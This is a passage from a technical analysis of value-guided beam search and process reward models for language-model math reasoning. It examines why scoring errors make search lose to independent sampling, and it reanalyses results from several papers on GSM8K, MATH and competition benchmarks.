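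In experiments, a partial solution counts as doomed if it fails every test rollout, but it may still have a small chance of succeeding if the search keeps it.

### When more candidates make selection worse

The adaptive beam search of Park and colleagues sometimes did better with fewer candidates, even though a larger pool is more likely to contain a valid one. Whether the search keeps a valid candidate depends on the kind of errors in the scores.

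Random errors of a well-behaved kind don't cause a decline. In the normal model above, with 5% of candidates valid, the odds that a candidate with score s is valid are

(0.05 / 0.95) × e^(s − 1/2).

The odds that a candidate is valid rise without limit as its score s rises. A candidate is valid 19% of the time if it scores 2, 39% if it scores 3, and 64% if it scores 4. A larger pool tends to have a higher top score, so its top candidate is more likely to be valid. The top candidate is valid 5% of the time in a pool of one, about 24% in a pool of 32, and about 40% in a pool of 256.

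This result depends on the tails of the error distribution. Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, so a very high score is much more easily explained by a valid candidate than by a doomed one with a lucky error. Heavy tails remove this advantage. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, in which huge errors are fairly common, the ratio of valid to doomed candidates peaks at 2.6 times its value in the whole pool, at a score of about 1.6. At much higher scores the difference in means is small compared with the errors, and the share of valid candidates returns to 5%. The result also requires the two groups' scores to have a similar spread. If the doomed candidates' scores are normal but spread twice as widely as the valid ones', the share of valid candidates peaks at a score of 1.33 and then falls towards zero.

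A decline happens only if doomed candidates become more common relative to valid ones at the very top of the scoring scale. A scoring model usually gives the same text the same score, and its errors come from features it scores wrongly. If the generator makes a certain plausible-looking mistake in a fixed share of its attempts, the scoring model will overrate that mistake each time.

In a simple case of such systematic overestimates, each candidate is valid with probability 0.05, wrong but scored above every valid one with probability 0.02, and otherwise wrong and scored below every valid one. The search keeps a valid candidate if the pool contains one and overrated candidates do not fill the beam, which for b = 4 means there are at most three of them.

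| Candidates (K) | The pool has a valid one | The search keeps a valid one, b = 4 | The search keeps a valid one, b = K/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| 64 | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 25% | nearly 100% |

At K = 32, the pool holds 0.64 overrated candidates on average, so they rarely fill all four places. At K = 256, it holds 5.1, which is usually enough to fill them, even though the pool also holds about 13 valid candidates. Valid candidates are more than twice as common as overrated ones at every pool size. As K grows, the chance of keeping a valid candidate rises at first, because more pools contain one, and then falls, because overrated candidates more often take every place.

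The last column shows that the decline comes from holding b fixed. When b grows with K, the search always keeps an eighth of the candidates, and only a fiftieth are overrated. A real scoring model is unlikely to divide candidates so neatly, but Yu, Li and Wang found a related pattern in the first selection of their search, which improved little, levelled off or got worse as they added candidates.

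### Correct steps that lead nowhere

Scoring the wrong target is one source of systematic error. A PRM that scores steps for correctness can cause the search to wrongly keep the list of trials in the rectangle problem and wrongly prune a partial solution with a harmless slip.

*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) compared a PRM of this kind with a value model on PRMBench, a benchmark for models that score reasoning steps. The PRM was better at detecting wrong steps early in a solution, and the value model was better at detecting them later. A plausible reason is that the success probability after one line still depends mostly on what the generator will write next, so a mistake there may change it only a little. Near the end, the probability is close to 0 or 1, and a mistake shows up clearly. If so, a value model's score is a weak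 signal of error when a beam search makes its first selections. However, the benchmark tests error detection, which is the PRM's own task, and doesn't measure how well either model identifies the partial solution most likely to succeed.

Chen and colleagues then built a model, BiRM, that makes both estimates. It is a language model with two output layers, one for the correctness of the steps so far and one for the success probability. A search ranks partial solutions by

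f = correctness + β × success probability,

where β sets the weight of the second term. The idea comes from A*, a classic search algorithm that adds the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the remaining cost. For the correctness labels, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each step. For the success labels, the generator wrote eight rollouts from each step.

The gains in beam search were moderate. With K = 100 and Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, BiRM reached 46.1% on MATH500, compared with 42.3% for the PRM and 41.1% for a value model trained on final answers alone. With Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 62.5%, 60.7% and 60.1%. Each figure is the best over several beam widths. BiRM also used a different β, from 1.0 to 3.5, for each base model and test set, an adjustment the other two models lack. Its success labels came from many extra rollouts, so part of the gain may come from better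 labels rather than combining the two estimates.

In the same experiments, best-of-N accuracy sometimes declined as N grew. When Chen and colleagues raised N from 128 to 512 with the Qwen2.5-7B generator, accuracy on Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese university entrance problems, fell from 43.6% to 41.3% with the value model trained on final answers but rose from 47.7% to 50.4% with BiRM. They attribute the declines to scoring models that misjudge correct solutions as wrong, but this can't be the whole explanation. If a model gave low scores to half of the correct solutions, the other half would still become more numerous as N grew, so accuracy would fall only if some wrong solutions also outscored that half.

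### Promising steps that score too low

Scores can also be too low for valid partial solutions. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models*, argue that this is a systematic fault of PRMs trained on rollouts. One of their examples is a GSM8K problem about a triathlon. Jon takes 170 minutes in total and beats James by 10 minutes, so James takes 180. Four candidate lines had these scores from a PRM:

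| Candidate line | Correct? | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| James took 170 − 10 = 160 minutes | no | 0.710 |
| The total time is 170 − 10 = 160 minutes | no | 0.661 |
| The total time is 10 minutes longer | yes | 0.657 |
| The total time is 10 minutes longer (another candidate) | yes | 0.648 |

A beam that kept two of these four would keep both wrong lines over both correct ones, by a margin of 0.004. A value model trained on final answers did much worse in the same example, giving about 0.91 to the wrong lines and at most 0.175 to the correct ones.

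Lee and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. In another of their examples, two sampled solutions share their first 93 tokens and diverge partway through the fourth step. One ends that step correctly with Stacy taking 21 ears of corn, while the other goes on to add 168 ears and gets the wrong answer. All rollouts from the end of the second version fail, so the labelling procedure marks the whole step as wrong, although only its last few tokens are wrong. They think the PRM therefore learns to give low scores to correct text.

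Their remedy is the token-supervised value model, or TVM. To label a token in its training data, they take the sampled solutions that are identical up to and including that token and compute the share that end correctly. In the corn example, the tokens that the two solutions share get 0.5. After the solutions diverge, the correct one's tokens get 1 and the other's get 0.

This account of the fault is incomplete. The PRM's training loss uses one label per step, which applies to the partial solution through that step. If the step ends in a mistake from which no rollout recovers, 0 is the correct label for that partial solution, and step-level beam search scores the same partial solution. The harm would therefore have to come from generalization. When two steps differ in a few tokens but have opposite labels, a PRM that can't distinguish them will give both a middling score, as in the triathlon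 example.

To measure the undervaluation, Lee and colleagues sampled 256 solutions to each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and used each model's scores to classify them as right or wrong, with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. The TVM's rate of rejecting correct solutions was 8 to 14 percentage points lower than the PRM's, and it accepted about as many incorrect ones as the PRM did. This difference matters for procedures that use a threshold, but it is weak evidence about beam search, which uses only the order of the scores.

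The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K for two generators fine-tuned on the MetaMath dataset. The beam search used K = 40 and b = 10.

| Scoring model | Mistral 7B, best-of-256 | Mistral 7B, beam search | Llama 3 8B, best-of-256 | Llama 3 8B, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model trained on final answers | 87.4 | 87.8 | 89.8 | 89.7 |
| PRM | 88.6 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 88.9 |
| TVM | 89.0 | 88.7 | 90.4 | 90.4 |

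On GSM8K, the PRM beats the value model trained on final answers at choosing among complete solutions but loses to it in beam search, for both generators. This would be expected if the PRM misranks unfinished solutions in particular. On MATH500, the PRM again led in best-of-256, by 0.9 and 0.6 points, but had no lead in beam search, where the TVM was 2.5 to 2.8 points ahead of both the PRM and the value model. Most of the differences on GSM8K are about the size of the sampling error, so the repeated pattern is more convincing than any single figure.

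It is harder to say why the TVM should beat a value model trained on final answers. Suppose 40 sampled solutions share a beginning with score v, and 30 of them succeed. With squared error, the loss is 40(v − 0.75)² + 7.5 if each solution keeps its own final label of zero or one, and 40(v − 0.75)² if all 40 get the TVM's averaged label of 0.75. The two losses differ only by a constant, so the same score minimizes both. The TVM's advantage must come from the training process, for instance because averaged labels are less noisy than zeros and ones in a small batch. Its predictions are only slightly closer to the true success probabilities. Measured against estimates from 256 samples per problem, the typical error fell from 0.281 to 0.258 for one generator and from 0.247 to 0.241 for another.

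### Longer steps that score too high

Some searches use no trained scoring model and instead rate a candidate by the probability a larger language model assigns to its text. Adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens would favour short steps, because each further token lowers the sum. The usual correction is to divide by the number of tokens. Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, found that the corrected score favours long steps instead. They split solutions by Qwen2.5-1.5B into steps and scored the first two steps of each solution with Qwen2.5-32B. Longer steps had higher average probabilities on GSM8K, MATH and Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems.

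Averaging token probabilities probably favors longer steps because the uncertain choices come at the start of a step and the rest follows from them. Suppose the first token has probability 0.3 and each later one 0.95. The geometric mean is 0.75 for a step of five tokens and 0.90 for a step of twenty. A wordy step would then score higher than a terse one even if both make the same choice. Step-level beam search does not prevent this, since its candidates have equal numbers of steps but not of tokens.

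Chegini and Feizi scored only one solution per problem, so they compared steps from different problems rather than competing candidates for the same step. Problems with long first steps may simply have more predictable text. Their result makes ranking errors likely but doesn't show how often they occur.

They avoid the issue by cutting the text into chunks of equal length, 20 tokens in the main experiments. The small model writes k candidate chunks, the large model scores them, and the search keeps only the highest-scoring one (b = 1). The table compares this with best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, using the same generator and likelihood score. Coverage refers to independent samples.

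| | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 71.0% | 78.6% | 83.8% |
| Best-of-N by likelihood | 55.8% | 53.4% | 52.6% |
| Chunks of 20 tokens by likelihood | 60.0% | 61.8% | 67.4% |

As the number of candidates grew, accuracy fell when the scorer chose among complete solutions and rose when it chose among chunks. The decline amounts to 16 problems, and the Llama models in the same experiments show no steady decline on MATH, so it may be partly chance. Chegini and Feizi conclude that the scorer works well but that best-of-N applies it too late, after every candidate has gone wrong. But at k = 32, coverage was 31 points above the accuracy of best-of-N, so the scorer often passed over a correct solution. Complete solutions also differ in length, while chunks don't, so the improvement with chunks could come from scoring earlier or from reducing the effect of length bias.

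Trained PRMs may have a length bias of their own, but the evidence is mixed. In a search over whole steps with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, solutions to GSM8K problems averaged 311 tokens, about twice the 159 that the small model writes when it always picks the most likely token. On MATH, the search produced shorter solutions than the small model did, averaging 589 tokens compared with 652.

### How one parent fills the beam

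After the first step of a beam search, many candidates continue the same parent, so we can no longer treat their errors as independent. The scoring model scores the whole partial solution, and whatever made it overrate the parent is still present in every child.

Suppose K = 8 and b = 2, and the first selection keeps a valid line that scores 0.70 and a doomed one that scores 0.90. The valid line's four continuations score 0.81, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.40, and the doomed line's score 0.92, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.85. The search keeps the top two, which both come from the doomed line, so a false retention at one step causes a selection failure at the next. The algorithm that Yu, Li and Wang use allows this because it pools all K continuations and doesn't limit how many it keeps from each parent. Their search prefers non-duplicate steps, but two children of the same parent can differ in wording and still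 share its mistake.

Each survivor has K/b children, so one parent's children can fill the beam in a single step if K/b is at least b, as when K = 100 and b = 10. If K = 20 and b = 10, each survivor has two children, and one parent's descendants need at least four selections to fill the beam.

The beam loses variety even when no parent is overrated. If the scores were pure noise, two random survivors would have the same parent with probability (K/b − 1)/(K − 1), which is 1/19 for K = 20 and b = 10, and 1/11 for K = 100 and b = 10. After ten further selections, the chance that two survivors still came from different first steps would be 58% for K = 20 and b = 10, 39% for K = 100 and b = 10, and 90% for K = 100 and b = 50. A beam's final solutions therefore represent fewer separate attempts than the same number of independent samples, and a mistake in a shared first step spoils every solution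 that shares it.

Chen and colleagues included these three settings in their beam searches, with three base models and three test sets. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over the nine combinations of model and test set when K rises from 20 to 100.

| Scoring model | b stays at 10 | b rises from 10 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| Value model trained on final answers | −0.8 | +0.6 |
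| BiRM | +0.2 | +1.4 |

With b fixed at 10, increasing the number of candidates fivefold lowered the PRM's accuracy in all nine combinations and the value model's in eight. When b grew in proportion to the number of candidates, the average loss disappeared. Lee and colleagues kept b at a quarter of K, and their accuracy on GSM8K with Mistral 7B rose from 86.1% at K = 20 to 87.9% at K = 100.

Most of the individual changes in Chen and colleagues' results are small compared with the variation between their three runs, and a beam of 50 also provides more complete solutions to choose from at the end. The pattern still fits the constructed case, in which extra candidates do harm only if the number of places in the beam stays the same. It also fits crowding by siblings, since raising K at a fixed b gives every parent more children. BiRM, the most accurate of the three scoring models, lost the least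 from the narrow beam.

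## When value-guided search loses to independent sampling

If extra candidates harm a narrow beam, the user can widen the beam as the budget grows. The same budget could instead be used to sample more independent solutions, with no pruning. Yu, Li and Wang compared search with independent sampling on GSM8K and MATH and found that search wins when the budget is small and loses when it is large. In other experiments, search lost by a smaller margin, showed no clear difference from sampling, or kept its advantage as the budget grew. The experiments differ in their definition of success, their measure of the budget, and the number of selections the search makes.

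### A lead that turns into a deficit

Yu, Li and Wang fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, to write solutions. They trained a value model for each on the final answers of 50 sampled solutions per GSM8K problem and 100 per MATH problem. They also trained PRMs on the *Math-Shepherd* labels, with separately fine-tuned generators. They varied b from 1 to 32, with K = 8b, and compared coverage, averaged over three runs, at equal numbers of complete solutions.

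With one complete solution, search was well ahead of independent sampling. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led by more than 20 percentage points, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. With the value model on MATH, independent sampling overtook search at only four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. At 32 solutions, search also trailed by about 10 points with the value model on GSM8K and by nearly 30 with the PRM on MATH. Search still gained coverage as the beam widened, but more slowly than independent sampling did.

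The next table breaks down DeepSeekMath 7B's results on MATH by the dataset's difficulty levels, from 1 (easiest) to 5. Each figure is the coverage of search minus that of independent sampling, in percentage points. For the "held-out" rows, Yu, Li and Wang trained the models only on the other four levels.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
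|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, held out | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, held out | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The value model's deficit at 32 solutions grows with every level, and holding a level out of training adds 6 to 9 points. The PRM's deficit is larger at every level but peaks at Level 4, and holding levels out adds only 1 to 2 points. The test set has 500 problems, or about 100 per level on average, so the 1.2-point lead on held-out Level 5 is roughly one problem. The deficits of 20 points or more are far too large to be chance.

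The way coverage grows partly explains the trend with difficulty. Eight independent attempts almost always solve a problem with p = 0.5, so further attempts add almost nothing. With p = 0.05, one attempt succeeds 5% of the time, but at least one of 32 succeeds 81% of the time. Extra independent attempts therefore add the most coverage on hard problems, so a search that gains little from a wider beam falls furthest behind independent sampling there.

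Yu, Li and Wang also raised K while keeping b at 8. On MATH and held-out Level 5, the extra candidates did not help and sometimes lowered coverage. Chen and colleagues saw similar results in their beam searches.

### How many failures come from bad selection

To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang examined the problems that value-guided search failed to solve with b = 8 and K = 64. They tested every candidate at every step for validity, with four rollouts on GSM8K and sixteen on MATH. They attributed a failure to generation if some step had no valid candidates, and to selection if some step had valid candidates but the search kept none of them.

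| | Failures from generation | Failures from selection |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, DeepSeekMath | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| GSM8K, Mistral | 16.5% | 83.5% |
| MATH, DeepSeekMath | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| MATH, Mistral | 22.9% | 77.1% |
| Held-out Level 4, DeepSeekMath | 15.7% | 84.3% |
| Held-out Level 5, DeepSeekMath | 18.8% | 81.2% |

The two definitions overlap because a selection failure usually leaves the next step with no valid candidates. The shares add up to 100%, so Yu, Li and Wang presumably counted whichever failure came first. Better selection at that point would not have solved every one of these problems, since a later step could still have gone wrong.

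The rollout test also makes errors. On MATH, it misses a candidate with a success probability of 0.05, such as the list of trials, 44% of the time. If that was the only valid candidate and the search dropped it, the test wrongly counts the failure as a generation failure.

The opposite error, counting a selection failure when the scores were not at fault, could be more common. Suppose all 64 candidates have the same success probability, 0.01, so that no selection rule can do better than any other. On MATH, each candidate has a 15% chance of passing the test, so at least one of the 64 almost certainly passes. But there is a 28% chance that none of the eight survivors passes, and the step then counts as a selection failure. With the four rollouts used on GSM8K, the chance of counting a selection failure is 65%. Nobody knows how many of the recorded failures are of this kind, so the figures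 of 77% to 89% are a rough guide to how often bad scores were at fault.

Another experiment tested only the first selection, with up to 256 versions of the first step. As the number of candidates grew, the share of problems with at least one valid candidate rose, but the share for which the scoring model kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. The gap between the two shares was smaller for wider beams but still substantial at b = 16, the widest tested. Luck in the rollouts can produce much of such a gap. If every first step has a success probability of 0.001 and each candidate gets sixteen rollouts, the chance that at least one candidate has a successful rollout is 12% with 8 candidates and 98% with 256. A beam of eight would contain such a candidate 12% of the time in both cases, however good the scores. Because luck would leave the beam's share constant, it cannot explain the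 declines, which more likely come from wrong scores, as in the constructed case where overrated candidates fill the beam.

Yu, Li and Wang also found that most selection failures happened at steps where few candidates were valid. This too would happen even if the scores were not at fault. A search that kept 8 of 64 candidates at random would miss every valid one 58% of the time when 4 were valid, 9% when 16 were, and 0.2% when 32 were. One remedy they tried, adding randomness to the selection, kept a valid candidate more often than taking the eight highest scores did, which is better evidence against the scores.

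### What coverage leaves out

Coverage counts a problem as solved by independent sampling if any sample is correct, even if no available method could pick out that sample. Suppose each sample has probability p = 0.2 of being correct on every problem in a set. On 75% of the problems, the scores are good and beam search always succeeds. On the other 25%, the scoring model ranks a common, plausible mistake above every correct line of reasoning, and beam search always fails. Search then covers 75% of the problems at any budget. Independent sampling covers 20% with one sample, 59% with four, 83% with eight and 99.9% with 32, so it overtakes search between four and eight samples.

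If the same scoring model must choose one answer from the independent solutions, it picks the plausible mistake on the difficult 25% whenever the sample contains one. With a large sample, best-of-N therefore gets about 75% right and never beats search. The scoring errors are the same in both comparisons, but independent sampling overtakes search only on coverage. Yu, Li and Wang's result therefore applies directly to tasks with a reliable final check, such as formal proofs, but does not show what happens when the scoring model must also choose the answer.

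Counting the budget in complete solutions favors search, which writes about eight times as many steps for each solution it returns. In the paper's own results with the value model on MATH, four independent solutions cover as many problems as a search with b = 4. A search with b = 1 should cover no more than that, yet it writes about as many steps as eight independent solutions. So at equal numbers of steps, search has lost its lead on MATH even at the smallest beam. By the same reasoning, PRM-guided search on GSM8K is behind from b = 2. At that beam it writes about as many steps as 16 independent solutions, which cover more problems than even a search with b = 16.

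### Accuracy at budgets up to 256

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy and counted steps in an earlier comparison, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 on the same 500 MATH test problems. They first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, but even best-of-N often found solutions that the PRM wrongly scored highly. They suspected that the solutions in PRM800K, which GPT-4 wrote, were too unlike those of their own generator. They then trained a PRM on rollouts from their generator, so its scores estimate the probability of success.

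The budget N is the number of candidates per step in beam search and the number of solutions in best-of-N, so both methods generate about the same number of steps. One version of beam search kept N/4 candidates at each step, and another kept the square root of N. Both methods scored each complete solution with the PRM, added up the scores of solutions that reached the same answer, and returned the answer with the highest total.

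Beam search was clearly better at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget rose towards 256, and it often ended below best-of-N. The PRM chose the final answer in both cases, so this loss cannot come from the flaw in the constructed example, where the same errors cap both methods. Snell and colleagues attribute it to the search finding text that the PRM scores too highly. Some of the solutions the search produced ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. Independent samples contain such text only as often as the generator writes it, whereas the search selects for it at every step.

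Snell and colleagues also tested lookahead search, which continues each candidate for up to k more steps, always choosing the most likely token, and uses the PRM's score at the end of that continuation. It generally did worse than the other methods given the same amount of computation, even though looking ahead should give better estimates of success. They count each candidate as using k + 1 times as much computation, so with k = 3 lookahead search gets only a quarter as many candidates. The result therefore shows that lookahead was a poor use of computation, but it doesn't show that lookahead made individual selections worse.

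In Yu, Li and Wang's results, the deficit at 32 solutions is smallest on the easiest problems, but Snell and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search (with N/4 survivors) became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. In the next two groups, beam search was consistently better. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

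The difference in measures could explain much of this. An easy problem counts as covered if a single survivor is correct, so search can overrate several wrong solutions without losing coverage, but it loses accuracy when a wrong answer gets the highest total score. On a hard problem with p = 0.05, 32 independent solutions contain 1.6 correct ones on average, which is usually enough for coverage but often too few for the correct answer to be selected. Independent sampling can therefore gain a lot of coverage on hard problems without a similar gain in accuracy. At small budgets the two experiments agree fairly well, since search helped Yu, Li and Wang's generators most at Levels 2 to 4.

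Snell and colleagues suggest choosing the method by problem difficulty. Using the best method for each difficulty group, they nearly matched best-of-64 with a generation budget of 16. However, they did not count the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 solutions per problem, eight times their largest budget.

### No clear difference at eight solutions

Cinquin and colleagues compared more kinds of search, but mostly at one small budget. Their generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and its matching PRM scored the steps. The table gives each method's average accuracy over 23 problem sets and the number of tokens the generator wrote. The p-values come from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests comparing each method with best-of-8 across the 23 sets.

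| Method | Accuracy | Tokens (millions) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last score | 72.7% | 82 | – |
| Beam search, 4 survivors, latest score | 71.8% | 202 | 0.126 |
| Beam search, 4 survivors, cumulative score | 71.9% | 210 | 0.189 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 | 0.987 |
| Beam search, 1 survivor, 6 candidates | 71.6% | 56 | 0.043 |
| Beam search, 1 survivor, 20 candidates | 71.2% | 187 | 0.039 |
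| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 | below 0.001 |

Beam search with four survivors and Monte Carlo tree search are not significantly worse than best-of-8. This doesn't show that they are equally good, since 23 sets of very different sizes give the test limited power. The result also can't be extended to large budgets. In Yu, Li and Wang's experiments, the curves crossed near eight solutions, so a small difference there would be unsurprising. The table does show that several forms of search used much more computation than best-of-8 with no benefit.

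The search with one survivor and six candidates is an exception in token use. It used about a third fewer tokens than best-of-8 and scored only 1.1 points lower. The fair comparison would be with best-of-5 or best-of-6, which might have scored just as close to best-of-8. Raising the number of candidates to 20 more than tripled token use without raising accuracy.

A single benchmark also distorts the average for Monte Carlo tree search. On MMLU-STEM, a collection of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, tree search scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that benchmark, tree search averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. Tree search, which uses the PRM only on complete solutions, was also slightly ahead on MATH, 89.1% to 88.2%, while both beam searches scored just under 87%. But for this small advantage, tree search used about eleven times as many tokens as best-of-8,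 enough to generate more than 80 independent solutions per problem.

Cinquin and colleagues also designed a search that decides how many continuations to sample at each step. From the scores seen so far, it estimates the distribution of the next score f, and it finds the threshold m* at which the expected gain from one more sample equals a set cost c:

E[max(0, f − m*)] = c.

If the best score so far is below m*, the search samples again. Otherwise it commits to the best candidate. This rule is optimal when the goal is a high score and each sample carries a penalty. It reached 70.5% accuracy with a constant penalty and 71.4% with a penalty that rose during the search, both significantly below best-of-8. So searching harder for a high score at each step did not lead to more correct answers.

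They attribute this to the PRM becoming less reliable further from the end of a solution. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also higher on GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM was trained on, than on the other datasets.

Even perfect scores would correlate less with the outcome early on, when the outcome is still uncertain. If a score equals the true success probability p, its correlation with the outcome is the standard deviation of p divided by that of the outcome. When half the partial solutions have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0.7, the correlation is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Near the end, when half have p = 0.05 and half have p = 0.95, it is 0.9. A correlation of 0.37 ten steps before the end is therefore compatible with good scores. It also comes from unusually long solutions, since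 the average one had fewer than ten steps. The correlation of 0.5 near the end is stronger evidence of scoring errors, because little uncertainty should remain by then. The seven-point gap between the accuracy of best-of-8 and its coverage is further evidence of such errors.

### A search that kept its lead

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that search stayed ahead of independent sampling as the compute budget grew. The models were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which write thousands of tokens of reasoning and often check and revise their own work. Such text is hard to divide into steps, so the search compares blocks of 4,096 tokens. The maximum length is 16,384 tokens, so a solution goes through at most four selections.

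The value model's training data came from four DeepSeek models, which together produced 14 solutions to each problem. Each solution was cut at four random points, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, continued from each cut. This gave 56 completions per problem, each labelled correct, incorrect or unfinished. Removing the problems that no completion solved left 2.5 million completions for about 45,000 problems. The value model, which also has 1.5 billion parameters, was trained to predict the label from every position in a completion, and its score is the predicted probability of "correct".

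The search generates N candidate blocks, keeps half of them and generates two continuations of each one it keeps, so it uses roughly as many tokens as N independent solutions. At larger budgets, Wang and colleagues split N among separate searches. A vote weighted by each solution's final score then chooses the answer. The next table gives accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter generator at N = 256, averaged over the AIME and the February Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) for 2024 and 2025, 120 problems in all.

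| Scoring model | Independent solutions, weighted vote | Search, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Their value model | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Preference model trained on their data | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

The preprint's abstract gives the 45.7% for a budget of 64, but its results table gives it for a budget of 256. The published version's abstract omits the figure.

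An unweighted vote among 256 independent solutions scored 39.7%, and the full method scored 6 points higher. The value model's weights account for 3.5 of these points and the search for the other 2.5, which is only three of the 120 problems. But search beat the weighted vote in all four competitions, by 1.6 to 3.9 points. Wang and colleagues chose their model checkpoint by its results on AIME 2024 and also tested the block size there, but the largest gain was in a different competition.

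For larger generators, Wang and colleagues compared search only with an unweighted vote, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from search. The gain over the vote was 5.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model with 128 solutions and 1.4 points for the 14-billion-parameter model with 64. On AIME 2025, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.6% with search and 67.0% with the unweighted vote. Wang and colleagues suggest that its results were weaker because its reasoning is too different from the value model's training data, which was completions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller number of solutions may also have contributed to the weaker results.

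Wang and colleagues underestimate the computation needed for scoring. They calculate that the value model adds 0.024% to the smallest generator's arithmetic, because it produces at most four scores per solution. But their formula counts only four tokens, while the value model has to read all 16,384 to produce those scores. Since the value model is as large as the generator, scoring roughly doubles the arithmetic for both the search and the weighted vote. An unweighted vote could therefore use about 512 solutions instead of 256 for the same amount of arithmetic. The extra solutions would probably add little, because the most common answer is usually clear after 256.

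A model takes less time per token to read text than to write it, so counting arithmetic operations overstates the delay that scoring causes. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), a paper on when a system should spend more computation on an answer, recommends comparing PRM-guided search with other methods on both tokens and latency, with calls to the scoring model included in both.

### Which differences matter

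The comparisons differ in several ways at once.

| | Measure | Budget counted in | Selections per solution | Search compared with independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Li and Wang | Coverage | Complete solutions | Up to 10 on GSM8K, 30 on MATH | Ahead at 1, behind at 32 |
| Snell and colleagues | Accuracy, weighted vote | Candidates per step | Up to 40 | Ahead at small budgets, often behind near 256 |
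| Cinquin and colleagues | Accuracy, highest score | Tokens reported, not equal | About 9 on average | No clear difference from best-of-8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy, weighted vote | Roughly equal tokens | At most 4 | Ahead as the budget grows |

The choice of measure alone could reconcile the results of Wang and colleagues with those of Yu, Li and Wang. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a coverage of 63.9% with 256 independent solutions, 18 points above the accuracy of the search. Wang and colleagues do not report the search's coverage. The search returns about half as many complete solutions, and it may well cover fewer problems than independent sampling and still score higher, because a larger share of its solutions are correct and the right answer wins the vote more often.

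Search's advantage over independent sampling also depends on the final vote. When Wang and colleagues returned the highest-scoring solution instead, search no longer had the same advantage. This matches the result of Cinquin and colleagues, who also returned the highest-scoring solution. Suppose three solutions to the rectangle problem give the answer 7, with scores of 0.6 each, and a fourth gives 8 with a score of 0.95. Choosing the highest-scoring solution gives 8, while the weighted vote gives 7, by 1.8 to 0.95. A search that selects for high scores is likely to produce overrated solutions like the fourth, and a vote limits the harm if those solutions don't agree on the same wrong answer.

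Training data also explain part of the difference. In the results of Wang and colleagues, search added 2.5 points with their own value model but only 0.4 with either of the older PRMs, which had been trained on short solutions. Search with the preference model gained 1.7 points, even though that model was trained only on pairs of complete solutions, one correct and one incorrect. Training on long reasoning may therefore matter more than labels on partial solutions, though differences of this size are uncertain. The amount of data could also matter. Yu, Li and Wang trained their value model for MATH on about 750,000 solutions to 7,500 problems, and they suggest larger scoring models and more training data as possible remedies but did not test either.

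But Snell and colleagues had a suitable measure, a weighted vote and matching training data, and their search still often fell behind independent sampling at large budgets. One of the main remaining differences is the number of selections. If each selection had a 5% chance of removing the last valid candidate, a search with four selections would keep a valid candidate 81% of the time, and one with thirty only 21%. Wang and colleagues tested block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens on AIME 2024 and got the best accuracy with 4,096 at all three budgets. Smaller blocks did worse, although they give the search more chances to abandon a bad solution early.

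Dividing the budget among separate searches also helped, and it helped more as the budget grew. With separate searches, an overrated partial solution can crowd out alternatives only within its own search. If a larger budget is used to run more searches of the same size, the pool of candidates at each selection does not grow.

Long reasoning probably makes the task easier in other ways. A model that checks its own work can recover from some mistakes, so fewer partial solutions are certain to fail. Up to half of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's unguided solutions also reached the length limit, often without an answer. The value model learned to give these low scores, and search reduced the average length from 12,793 tokens to 11,219. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from avoiding unfinished solutions, which are rarely a problem in the other experiments, where solutions are short.

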